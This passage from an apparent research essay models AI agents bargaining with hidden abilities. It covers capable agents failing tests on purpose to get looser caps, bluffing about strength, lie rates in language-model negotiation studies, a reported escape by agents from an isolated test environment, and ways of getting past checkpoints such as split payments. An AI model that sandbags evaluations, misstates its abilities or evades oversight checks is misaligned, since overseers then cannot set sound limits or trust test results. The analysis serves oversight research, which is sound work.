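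If the company knows the bias and the agent can handle every order, the best cap is 100 minus the bias. For example, if the bias is 40, the best cap is 60. That cap stops the agent whenever the right amount is above 20. Those amounts range evenly from 20 to 100 and average 60, so 60 is the best single amount to spend on all of them.

#### When abler agents are more biased

Suppose half the agents can handle orders up to 80 and have a bias of 10, while the other half can handle orders up to 100 and have a bias of 40. If the company could tell them apart, it would let the less able agents spend up to 80 and cap the more able agents at 60.

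The company can't use these caps if it has to rely on tests. A more capable agent would fail the harder tests on purpose, receive the cap of 80, and then spend up to 80 whenever it liked. Any cap that rises as proven ability falls has the same problem, so the cap must stay the same or rise as proven ability rises.

With that restriction, the best the company can do is to give every agent the same cap, here about 71. These are the company's average losses:

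| How the company sets the caps | Cap for less able agents | Cap abler agents end up with | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows each agent's type | 80 | 60 | 423 |
| It trusts the tests, and abler agents fail on purpose | 80 | 80 | 490 |
| It sets one cap for everyone | 71 | 71 | 468 |

Trusting the tests is worse than not testing at all. Bergemann and colleagues prove that whenever bias rises with ability, even the best caps based on tests do no better than the best single cap for all agents.

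Some of the harm falls on the honest, less able agents. They have a small bias and could safely spend up to 80, but the company can't tell them from abler agents pretending to be weak. It therefore lowers their cap to 71, and the average squared error on their orders rises from 100 to 147. Even weaker agents might not be harmed. If the less able agents could only handle orders up to 60, the company could cap everyone at 60, which would be ideal for the abler agents and would not restrict the weaker ones.

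#### When abler agents are less biased

With the biases swapped, the less able agents have a bias of 40 and the abler ones a bias of 10. If the company knew each agent's type, it would cap the less able agents at 60 and the abler ones at 90. It can use the same caps when it has to rely on tests, because an abler agent will prove its ability to get the cap of 90, and a less able agent that wants that cap can't pass the tests. The company's average squared error is 417, as low as if it knew every agent's type, compared with 468 under the best common cap.

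Bias might also rise with ability and then fall, for instance if only the most capable systems came to share human values. The company should then set the same cap for some agents with similar abilities, and a looser cap for agents that prove they are among the most capable.

Whether testing helps therefore depends on how bias changes with ability. The model assumes that companies know this relationship, but they don't know it for future AI systems. The model also leaves out direct tests of bias, which would help a company tell the two kinds of agent apart without relying on what they can do. The result covers only what a company can gain by tailoring caps to ability, so tests may still have other uses, such as finding out which tasks an honest agent can do well.

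### A larger share for the needier agent

Some rules for dividing resources give more to the weaker party. A golf handicap, for example, gives weaker players extra strokes, and golfers call a player who keeps a falsely high handicap a sandbagger.

Suppose A and B share 100 hours of computing time, and a manager wants both to finish the same number of tasks. B finishes two tasks an hour. A strong A also finishes two, but a weak A finishes only one. The manager would give a strong A 50 hours and a weak A about 67. If the manager believes every claim of weakness, a strong A that claims to be weak also gets about 67 hours. It can finish the 67 tasks the manager expects in about 33 hours and use the rest for something else.

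This deception works only while A can hide what it does with the spare time. An agent that claims a larger share in every round has to keep its output low for as long as the arrangement lasts, whereas a surprise attack needs to succeed only once.

If the manager can't tell the types apart and thinks they are equally likely, it might plan for an average A that finishes 1.5 tasks an hour. It would then give every A about 57 hours. A strong A gets 7 hours more than it should under the rule, and a weak A gets 10 fewer. The weak A finishes 57 tasks while B finishes 86, although the rule was meant to equalize the number of tasks they finish.

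## Which bluffs remain possible

A strong agent that asks for extra computing time pretends to be weaker than it is. A bluffing agent does the opposite and pretends to be stronger, or more determined, than it is. B can respond to either by asking for proof, but how well that works depends on what A has claimed:

| A's false claim | What happens when B asks for proof |
|---|---|
| "I can factor 600-bit numbers in an hour" | A fails or refuses, and B stops believing it |
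| "I know a flaw in your software" | A can refuse, because an agent that really knew of one might refuse too |
| "Someone else has offered me more" | A has to show an offer that B can check, or give a good reason for keeping it private |
| "I would rather fight than take less than 60 points" | A can prove its strength, but that doesn't settle what it would choose |
| "I can't accept less than 60 points" | A's refusals prove nothing, though accepting less would disprove the claim |
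| "I can't factor 600-bit numbers" | A fails, which a strong agent could do on purpose |

### Claims that a demonstration exposes

Suppose A, a weak agent, claims it can factor 600-bit numbers in an hour. B multiplies two secret primes, sends A the product and waits an hour. A's failure doesn't prove that it is unable, since a strong agent can fail on purpose. But an agent that wants to look strong has no reason to do so, so B can safely treat the claim as false.

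If B catches a weak A bluffing in the contest over 100 points, it offers A 30 points, the same as if it had known A's strength from the start. A therefore loses nothing by bluffing in a single encounter, so B should ask for a demonstration every time. B also has to ask for the right demonstration, because a valid proof of a model's size wouldn't expose an agent whose large model can do no more than a small one.

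### Demonstrations that a strong agent would refuse

An agent can lose some strengths by demonstrating them. If A is strong only because of a flaw in B's software, B can repair the flaw once A has shown it and then offer A 30 points instead of 60. Even a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the details of the flaw, would give B a reason to search for it or replace the software.

Rivals can also benefit from learning that something is possible. Suppose a rival can give up 10 points to search for a new kind of attack, and finding one would gain it 40 points. If it thinks the search has a 10% chance of success, the expected gain is only 4 points, so it doesn't search. If A's demonstration raises that estimate to 50%, the expected gain rises to 20 points and the search becomes worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the details of their cryptographic discoveries secret, but other researchers learned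 from the announcement that there was something to find.

A demonstration may also provoke a second opponent. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack pre-emptively if it is building up its strength. The country may do best to leave both unsure, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

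These costs change what B can infer from a refusal. Suppose that if A proves its strength, the two sides evenly split what they save by not fighting, so a strong A gets 70 points. If A refuses to prove it, B makes a single offer of 30 or 60, as before. A strong A that refuses gets 60 points whether it accepts an offer or fights, so it proves its strength only if doing so costs it less than 10 points.

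Now suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is weak. If every strong agent could demonstrate its strength while losing few points, a refusal would reveal that A is weak, and B would offer 30. But suppose half of the strong agents would lose more than 10 points by demonstrating their strength. Out of 1,000 agents, 250 weak ones and 375 strong ones then refuse, so 40% of those that refuse are weak. At that percentage, B does equally well by offering 30 or 60. If slightly more of the strong agents refuse, B does better by offering 60, and a weak A gets 30 points more than it would if B knew it was weak.

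If A is weak, it should therefore claim a strength that a real owner would want to hide. Claiming to know an undisclosed software flaw is a better bluff than claiming to own more processors, because a real owner would lose little by showing the processors. B can make this bluff harder by accepting more discreet proof, such as by letting a neutral party watch A break into a test copy of the software. If most strong agents would lose fewer than 10 points by giving proof this way, a refusal again suggests weakness.

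### Neither proving nor denying

If strong agents have reasons to stay silent, a weak agent may be able to bluff by staying silent too. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies this tactic among states that may have weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had none, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies to attack. Israel's ambiguity about nuclear weapons may instead be a way to deter attackers without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

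In the model, a small power faces a big power that may attack it:

1. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons, and the investment may fail.
2. It learns privately whether it now has weapons.
3. It decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes.
4. The big power decides whether to attack.

Only the big power knows whether it is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove doesn't want to attack, and a hawk attacks in any case. An opportunist attacks a country that it knows is unarmed, but weapons deter it if it thinks their owner is probably an ordinary government. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy", meaning someone who might share the weapons with terrorists, and only the leader knows whether this is so. Inspectors can find weapons, but they can't tell whether a leader is crazy.

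If the big power didn't worry much about crazy leaders, armed countries would admit inspectors and it could infer that the countries that refused were unarmed, as in other cases of unravelling. But a crazy leader values the weapons more in peacetime than other leaders do, and so has more to gain from preventing an attack. If nobody is expected to admit inspectors and one country does, the big power may conclude that this country's leader is crazy and attack. Armed countries may therefore prefer to keep inspectors out. The model always has one stable outcome in which the big power learns who is armed and another in which nobody admits inspectors.

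Suppose the big power has a 25% chance of being a dove, a 50% chance of being an opportunist and a 25% chance of being a hawk. With full disclosure, it attacks an unarmed country with probability 75% and an armed one with probability 25%. Weapons are then so useful that every small power tries to get them unless they are very expensive. With full ambiguity, the big power can't tell armed countries from unarmed ones. If half of the opportunists take the risk and attack, both kinds of country face a 50% chance of attack. Secret weapons would still help in a war, but they don't make an attack less likely. If weapons are expensive enough, an ordinary government will sometimes decide not to invest in them.

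The big power can therefore gain from not knowing whether a small power is armed. Baliga and Sjöström prove that for some range of weapons costs, every type of big power prefers ambiguity to disclosure, because fewer small powers arm. When weapons are cheaper, small powers are likely to seek them anyway, and some opportunists prefer to know which attempts failed. Small powers can gain or lose from ambiguity. In the example, it lowers the risk for an unarmed country from 75% to 50% but raises it for an armed one from 25% to 50%.

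When some opportunists prefer disclosure, there can be a third outcome, in which the big power first sends a tough or a conciliatory message. A tough message leads the small power to invest and to reveal any weapons it gets, so the opportunists with the most use for this information send that one. Hawks and doves send the conciliatory message, because inspections wouldn't change what they do and they only want the small power not to arm. This works only if hawks aren't too common compared with doves, since otherwise the conciliatory message wouldn't reassure the small power.

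Inspectors in this model can also prove that a country is unarmed, whereas most AI agents have no equivalent way to prove inability. But the three outcomes don't depend on that kind of proof, because an unarmed country never gains by using it. They do require a second secret that makes proving strength dangerous. An AI agent that proves it can break into B's systems may make B wonder what it intends to do there. If strong agents keep quiet for this reason, weak ones can keep quiet too, and B can't tell them apart by their silence.

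### Claims about what A would choose

Even if A can demonstrate its strength perfectly without losing any points, some bluffs remain possible, because what A will accept depends on more than its chance of winning. Suppose A has proved that it would win a fight with probability 0.7, but only A knows whether it would lose 10 points or 30 by fighting. A fight is then worth 60 points to A in the first case and 40 in the second.

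If B offers 40 points, A accepts if its cost of fighting is 30, and B keeps 60. If A's cost is 10, it fights, and B ends up with 20. If B offers 60, A always accepts and B keeps 40. The two offers are equally good for B when both costs are equally likely. If B thinks the lower cost is more likely, it offers 60. An A with the higher cost then gets 20 points more than if B knew its cost, so it has bluffed successfully about its resolve even though it told the truth about its strength.

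States try to prove resolve through their actions. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) distinguishes two ways to do this. A state can sink costs, by spending money it won't get back whatever happens, or tie its hands, by making backing down less attractive than fighting. Mobilising troops does both, since it costs money and improves the chance of winning. Slantchev finds that bluffing is possible in equilibrium when mobilisation has both effects, unlike in models that include only one.

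An AI agent, A, could do something similar by renting 10,000 GPUs before its talks with B. B can check that A has the GPUs, and having them makes a fight more attractive to A, but A may still plan to back down if B stands firm.

An outside option, meaning what A could get elsewhere if the talks fail, is easier to check. "C has offered me 50 points" is an existence claim, and A can prove it with a signed offer that B can authenticate. If A invented the offer, it has no signed offer to show. It can still claim that the offer is confidential, and B's response should depend on how often real offers are confidential.

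### "I can't go any lower"

Sellers often lie about the lowest price they would accept by claiming they are unable to go lower, as in "I can't go below $2.30". Taken literally, this means the seller would refuse any lower price. A seller who is bluffing can refuse an offer of $2.20 as easily as one who isn't, so a refusal doesn't prove the claim. Accepting $2.20 would disprove it, but the buyer can test the claim only by holding out for a lower price, and may lose the deal if the claim is true.

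The $2.30 example comes from a negotiation over a loaf of bread in the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides. The seller's real limit was $1.32, but the deal closed at $2.30. In another negotiation, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told the buyer that $1.20 was its bare minimum for two pounds of bananas. The buyer, which had already offered $1.40, then raised its offer to $1.55 and paid that. The two sellers made much the same claim, and neither gave the buyer any way to check it.

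A claim like this would be more convincing if the agent's owner had set a limit that the agent couldn't change. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recall the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness is often strength in bargaining. A negotiator with no authority to concede is an example. But showing B the written limit proves only that someone set it, and B may suspect that the owner would raise it to save the deal.

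A language model may also break a limit that it really has, because the limit is usually just an instruction in its prompt. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) included negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. Sellers accepted less than their own limit in 0% to 2.3% of these negotiations, depending on the model. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. Like other claims of inability, even an honest "I can't go lower" may therefore be wrong, because an untried approach might still get the agent to agree.

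An agent's earlier offers can also refute its claim that it cannot accept less. In one set of negotiations in *Who Should Know What?*, two different models had full information and at most six messages. The last message contained an offer in 70 of the 90 negotiations, and in 53 of those 70 the agent asked for better terms than in its previous proposal. If it had also said that it could accept nothing less, its previous proposal would have contradicted it.

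### How often language models make false claims

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found fewer outright lies than misleading statements in their experiments, though the rate depends on the judge. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each bargaining against a copy of itself for up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

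When either of the two Claude models or GPT-5.2 negotiated knowing both sides' limits, GPT-5.2 as judge gave it the lowest honesty score, for outright lies, in 4% to 7% of cases. GLM 5.2 as judge gave that score in 10% to 25%. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations without seeing the judges' scores and was stricter on average than all three judge models compared. The higher figures may therefore be closer to the truth, but one rater and 20 negotiations are weak evidence.

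The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B, the small open model that became less honest as it learned to make a profit, for its share of the gains from trade and never for lying. Training lowered its honesty score as a seller facing a less informed buyer by 0.44 points with one method and 0.72 with the other, on the scale from 0 to 4. With the second method, the untrained buyer lost money because the average price was higher than the goods were worth to it.

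Messages helped this seller close deals more than they helped it raise prices. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the offers, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5% when the buyer was better informed. The few deals the seller closed were still at high prices.

Negotiators rarely invented outside options in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with four OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. o4-mini invented an outside option 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. Models did so more often when they had no details about the house and similar properties nearby.

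Some of the models revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it. In other runs, Shah and colleagues varied the strength of the models' outside options and the time pressure on them. Sellers in a weak position still opened at very high prices. A buyer could therefore learn little about a seller's real position from its opening price, whether or not the seller meant to bluff.

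Other models lied far more often in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which uses negotiation exercises from business school courses, such as agreeing on a job offer or a licence. It reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models had single-digit or low double-digit rates. The scenarios and scoring differ too much from those in the other studies to compare the percentages directly. Still, the setting seems to matter, since GPT-5.2 rarely told outright lies about groceries when it was also the judge.

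The bilateral trade study by Bergemann and colleagues recorded profits, completed deals and broken limits in 15,000 negotiations among five models. The most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually, which brought it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen3. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the deals but lowered that share. The study didn't measure truthfulness, so it can't show whether either kind of training made the models less honest.

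### Whether the lies work

A false claim can influence a language model. In an example from *Who Should Know What?*, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose cost was 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below the seller's cost. The goods were worth 26.6 to the buyer, so a price of 25 would have benefited both. In its reasoning, the buyer treated the statement as evidence about the seller's cost.

But bold offers seem to matter more than clever lies. In the grocery negotiations, the less informed side got the larger share by making bold offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for negotiations over several issues at once. The models correctly worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use it to get better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. These agents behave quite differently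 from B, which weighs every claim and every silence before it makes an offer in the 100-point contest.

None of these experiments tests lies about ability. Their agents have private values, costs and outside options, and cannot demand demonstrations from each other. Payne's simulated nuclear crises tested bluffs about intentions. Threats in those simulations led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

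Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, come closest to testing claims about ability. They asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 software tasks and how much text they would need to process and produce. The estimates were inaccurate, and auctions based on them assigned tasks differently from auctions based on full information. Showing the models results from earlier experiments improved the estimates but only modestly improved the auctions. The study measures error rather than deception, but error makes bluffs harder to identify, because an agent that fails to do what it promised may have believed it could.

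Researchers could test bluffs about ability by giving some models a secret method that works, letting their opponents demand a demonstration, and varying how much a model loses by giving one. If the models reason like the agents in the 100-point contest, those without the method should get away with claiming to have it more often once a strong agent would lose more by demonstrating than it would gain from proving its strength.

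## Reaching agreement when weakness cannot be proved

Some strong agents refuse to demonstrate their strength because the other side could use what it learned against them, so weak agents can also refuse and pretend to be strong. A binding promise about how the other side will use the information can remove this reason to refuse. The promise doesn't let a weak agent prove that it is weak, but the two sides can sometimes agree without such a proof by using deposits, limits on actions or the surrender of hardware.

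### Disclosure in exchange for a promise

In the war model of DiGiovanni and Clifton, inspectors who confirm that a country is strong also learn where it is vulnerable. Suppose that A, in the contest over 100 points, has a vulnerability that would cause it to lose 15 points if B exploited it. If a strong A simply proves its strength, B offers 60 points and then exploits the vulnerability. That leaves A with 45, so A would rather fight and get 60.

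With these numbers, DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is for A to reveal its type only if B has made a binding promise to concede 70 points and not exploit the weak point. B then keeps 30 points instead of the 20 it would expect from a fight, and A gains too.

In the general version, each agent learns its own type, and then all of them submit "devices" at the same moment. A device is a binding rule, such as a program, that determines to whom the agent reveals its type and how it acts. Both can depend on the other agents' devices, as follows:

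- If every agent submits the agreed device, they reveal their types to one another and carry out the plan they agreed for those types.
- If one agent submits a different device, the others reveal their types to one another but not to that agent, and act together to hold its payoff down.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives every type at least what it could get if the others acted to minimize its payoff. No agent then gains by changing its device. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

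Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents that can make conditional promises but can't verify each other's types. It covers only outcomes in which no type gains by lying. That excludes a plan that gives 70 points to a strong A and 40 to a weak one, because a weak A would claim to be strong.

Two programs that each wait for the other to cooperate could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs therefore simulate each other, and with a small probability ε they cooperate without checking, which ends the chain of simulations. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the largest possible payoff is 100 points and ε is 1%, then by their formula, cheating gains at most about 2 points.

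Sharing a program can also reveal the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device refused to disclose. They acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and the power to make binding promises that the theorem requires.

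### When agents can prove only a minimum strength

The theorem assumes that every agent can prove its exact type. An agent that can prove only a minimum strength can't do this unless it is the strongest possible type. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, also considers agents that can reveal part of their type, but assumes they can prove any true statement about it, including upper limits. Neither version covers agents that can prove only lower limits, so what follows is an inference from the proof, not a published result.

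With two agents, the threat of punishment still works even if weakness cannot be proved. The punishment has to work against every type of the agent that broke the agreement, so the punisher doesn't need to know which type it faces. With three or more agents, the punishers may need to know each other's types to coordinate, and they may be unable to prove them.

Carrying out the agreed plan is the step that fails, because the plan depends on each agent's exact type, and a strong A can withhold certificates to be treated as a weak one. An outcome therefore remains achievable only if no type prefers the treatment of a weaker type. This is half of Forges's condition. The other half, that no type gains by claiming to be stronger, is not needed here.

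The 100-point contest passes this test. B can promise 70 points to an A that proves its strength and 40 to one that doesn't. A strong A that hid its strength would get 40 from the deal or 60 from a fight, so it proves its strength, and a weak A doesn't have to prove anything.

A defence pact can fail the test. Suppose B can protect A against thieves, who attack strong agents more often because they have more to steal. A is equally likely to be weak or strong:

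| | Weak A | Strong A |
|---|---|---|
| What protection is worth to A | 20 | 60 |
| What B gives up to provide it | 10 | 50 |
| Charge if B knows A's type | 15 | 55 |

If A can prove its exact type, A and B each gain 5 points, whatever that type is. If A can prove only a minimum strength, a strong A proves nothing and gives B only 15 points, so B loses 35 points by protecting it. A single charge doesn't work either, because a weak A won't give more than 20 points and protecting A takes 30 from B on average. B could charge 55 points and protect only strong agents, but a weak A would go without protection that would have benefited both sides. Partial protection at a lower charge would help, but B couldn't meet more than a third of a weak A's needs without losing points overall.

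The guarantee of efficiency can therefore fail when A gains by seeming weak. Binding promises still remove one motive for hiding strength, because A gains nothing from surprise if it can't break a promise not to attack.

### Promises that clash

Agents may fail to agree even when they have no private information and can fully rely on each other's promises. DiGiovanni (2026) models this case in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. The model, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, has two phases. In the first, each agent can bind itself to constraints on the program that will bargain for it, and can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's promises. In the second, each agent knows the other's program, and the programs state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If one program insists on 50% of the prize and the other on 70%, the talks fail.

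DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains why this could happen. Suppose B waits to read A's program before choosing its own, to make sure that their demands are compatible. A can anticipate this and write a program that demands more from anyone who reads it before choosing. B may then prefer to choose blindly and risk a conflict. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that AI agents will reach an equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. This doubt also limits the theorem about conditional disclosure, which shows that good equilibria exist but not that agents will reach one.

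DiGiovanni expects that private information wouldn't change which remedies look most promising. One is what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever their original strategies were.

For example, A and B might agree to replace any fight with a simulated contest that has the same odds but takes only 1 point from each side instead of 10. If they made the same demands as before, failed talks would leave them with a combined 98 points instead of 80, and A wouldn't have to prove anything about its strength beforehand. But B takes more risks when a fight takes less, so the agents would also have to promise to bargain as if a fight still took 10 points from each.

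### A deposit against hidden strength

One success refutes a claim of inability, so A can back its claim with a deposit held by a neutral party. A loses the deposit if anyone ever shows that it has the ability it claimed to lack.

Suppose A gains 10 points if B treats it as weak, and a strong A could gain another 30 by later using its hidden ability. With a deposit of 40 points, a strong A has these options:

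| What a strong A does | Gain from B's treatment | Gain from using the ability | Deposit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits its strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poses as weak and never uses the ability | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Poses as weak and uses the ability | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

If A is strong, it still gains by posing as weak, but it no longer profits from using the ability. A larger deposit wouldn't stop A from posing, because A gets the whole deposit back if it never uses the ability. B therefore can't conclude that A is weak, only that a strong A has a reason to behave like a weak one, which may be all B needs.

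The deposit does reveal A's type if a strong A gains more by admitting its strength than by posing as weak. Suppose a strong A could gain 15 points by using its ability even when B knows about it, but only 10 by posing as weak. Only a weak A would then post the deposit, so B could infer a weakness that A cannot prove.

#### Noticing, tracing and collecting

The deposit deters a strong A only if someone notices that A has used the ability, traces the act to A and collects the deposit. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time. A's expected loss is then about 29 points, slightly less than the 30 it gains, so it uses the ability.

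Tracing is easier in some systems that already use deposits. Many blockchains, the shared ledgers behind digital currencies, require the validators that approve transactions to post collateral. *STAKESURE* (2024) describes how a blockchain can "slash" this collateral if a validator provably breaks the rules, for instance by signing two conflicting versions of the ledger. Anyone can check the two signatures, which serve as a witness and identify whose key made them. Using a hidden ability, however, may leave no signature. If the factors of B's secret key appear online, they prove that somebody found them, but not that A did.

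The deposit also works only if A can still lose it after a conflict. In an example in *STAKESURE*, validators who take a bribe to join an attack lose their collateral if the attack fails but keep it if it succeeds. Similarly, if A wins a conflict, it might take control of whoever holds its deposit, and if A can forge digital signatures, it might take the deposit back. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) cites a result by Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden that an attacker can exploit network delays to withdraw its collateral before punishment. It argues that security claims must rest on an analysis of incentives and enforcement, not on the amount nominally at stake.

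If B receives A's lost deposit, B could gain 40 points by framing A. Destroying the deposit, as in the *STAKESURE* example, removes this temptation but leaves B without compensation.

#### Deposits for AI agents

Researchers have proposed deposits for AI agents, mainly to back promises about conduct rather than claims of inability. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider registers a promise and deposits collateral, and software records what the agent does. A user who suspects a violation posts a bond and files a challenge. If a verifier finds that the records prove the violation, the user receives a fixed payment. The provider's first deposit has to cover only one such payment, so later claimants may have to wait. The scheme would also miss an ability that the agent used outside a recorded session.

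*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit GPU-hours instead of money, but leaves the detailed design to later work. Deposits may be especially useful where agents can return under a new name after misbehaving and so have little reason to protect their reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which studies markets without persistent identities, notes that a deposit tied to an agent's business gives the agent more to lose through misconduct.

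If A is weak, it may still find a deposit unattractive, because it has to tie up 40 points to gain 10. A new training method could also give A the ability after A posts the deposit. A should therefore promise not to use the ability, rather than promise never to have it.

### Limits on actions

B often cares less about what A could do than about what A does, which is easier to check. For example, a program can check whether a payment exceeds $10,000 before letting it through. The result doesn't depend on what A could do with other prompts, tools or training.

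Tian separates an agent's capability (what it can do) from its authorization (what others permit it to do). An agent may know more about its capability than anyone else, but its overseer can still control its access to tools, communication channels, computing power and transactions. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of systems in which an agent submits each proposed action for approval. "No payment above $10,000 gets through" is still a universal claim, but it is about a short program designed for this purpose, so it may be provable.

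An agent's response to a proposed limit can also be evidence of its strength. In the version of the contest where B can prepare for a surprise attack, surprise is worth 20 points to a strong A and nothing to a weak one. Suppose A can send all its traffic to B through a gateway that protects B as well as preparing would. A weak A loses nothing by accepting the gateway, so B can treat a refusal as a sign of strength and prepare. If B makes the only offer, a strong A gets 60 points whether or not it accepts the gateway, so it can no longer gain from surprise. B also doesn't have to give up 12 points to prepare against agents that accept.

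If A accepts the gateway, B still doesn't know whether A would win a fight with probability 0.4 or 0.7, so B may offer too little and end up in a fight.

A limit also works only on actions that pass through the checkpoint and that the checkpoint can recognise. A program that checks the size of each payment will allow ten payments of $9,000 unless its designers planned for split payments. A strong agent might also break through the checkpoint, much as OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. B therefore needs a checkpoint that would withstand the strongest A it considers possible.

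### Giving up hardware or access

A can also make itself weaker while B watches. Suppose A hands 1,500 GPUs to a neutral party. B can count them, so it knows how much A has given up but not how much A has left. If B thought A had between 2,000 and 3,000 GPUs, it now thinks A has between 500 and 1,500. The range is as wide as before, but B now has to prepare for at most 1,500 GPUs instead of 3,000.

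That can be enough to prevent a war. In the three-round contest, B attacks at once if it knows that A will grow stronger, and A expects 110 points from the war. If A gives up the hardware it would need to grow, and B is confident that A can't replace it, A can get 130 points from a peaceful deal. A therefore gains by giving up the hardware if it is worth less than 20 points to A for other purposes. An A that was never going to grow can gain as much if B would otherwise have attacked it by mistake, and B doesn't need to find out which kind of A it faces.

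A shouldn't hand the hardware to B, since that would make B stronger and could give A a reason to fear an attack. Giving up access is easier to reverse than giving up machines, because a cloud company that closes A's account can reopen it. Deleting a model is harder to verify than either, since A could keep a copy on an undisclosed drive. In every case, A might later buy or rent replacements, so B has to keep monitoring A.

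### Handicaps that signal strength

Giving something up can also make an agent look stronger. Reich (2022) argues in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps* that states can signal strength by deliberately reducing their ability to fight or by not using all of it.

Reich's example comes from the American Civil War. In July 1862, after a series of Union defeats, President Lincoln proposed to declare all slaves in Confederate-held territory free. His secretary of state, Seward, warned that this would look desperate and might encourage Britain and France to intervene on the Confederate side. Lincoln waited until the Union had won at Antietam. By holding back a measure that he expected to weaken the enemy, he signalled confidence that the Union could win without it.

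In Reich's model, a handicap signals strength if strong types can fight well despite it and weak types can't. Suppose A makes the demand in the 100-point contest. If A is weak, it can get 50 points by admitting it. If A is strong, it demands 80, and B has to reject this demand 60% of the time, because otherwise a weak A would make it too.

Now suppose a handicap would lower a strong A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.68 and a weak A's from 0.4 to 0.1. A weak A that copied the handicap would expect 0 points from a fight, so B can accept a handicapped A's demands more often without giving a weak A a reason to bluff. A strong A with the handicap demands 78 points, and B rejects the demand only 36% of the time. A expects about 71 points, compared with 68 without the handicap.

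If A hands over 1,500 GPUs, it may therefore be trying to avoid a war, or it may have found a method that makes the GPUs unnecessary. B should ask which type of A would lose least by giving them up. If A wants to reassure B, it should give up something that a strong A needs more than a weak one, such as the network access it would use for a surprise attack.
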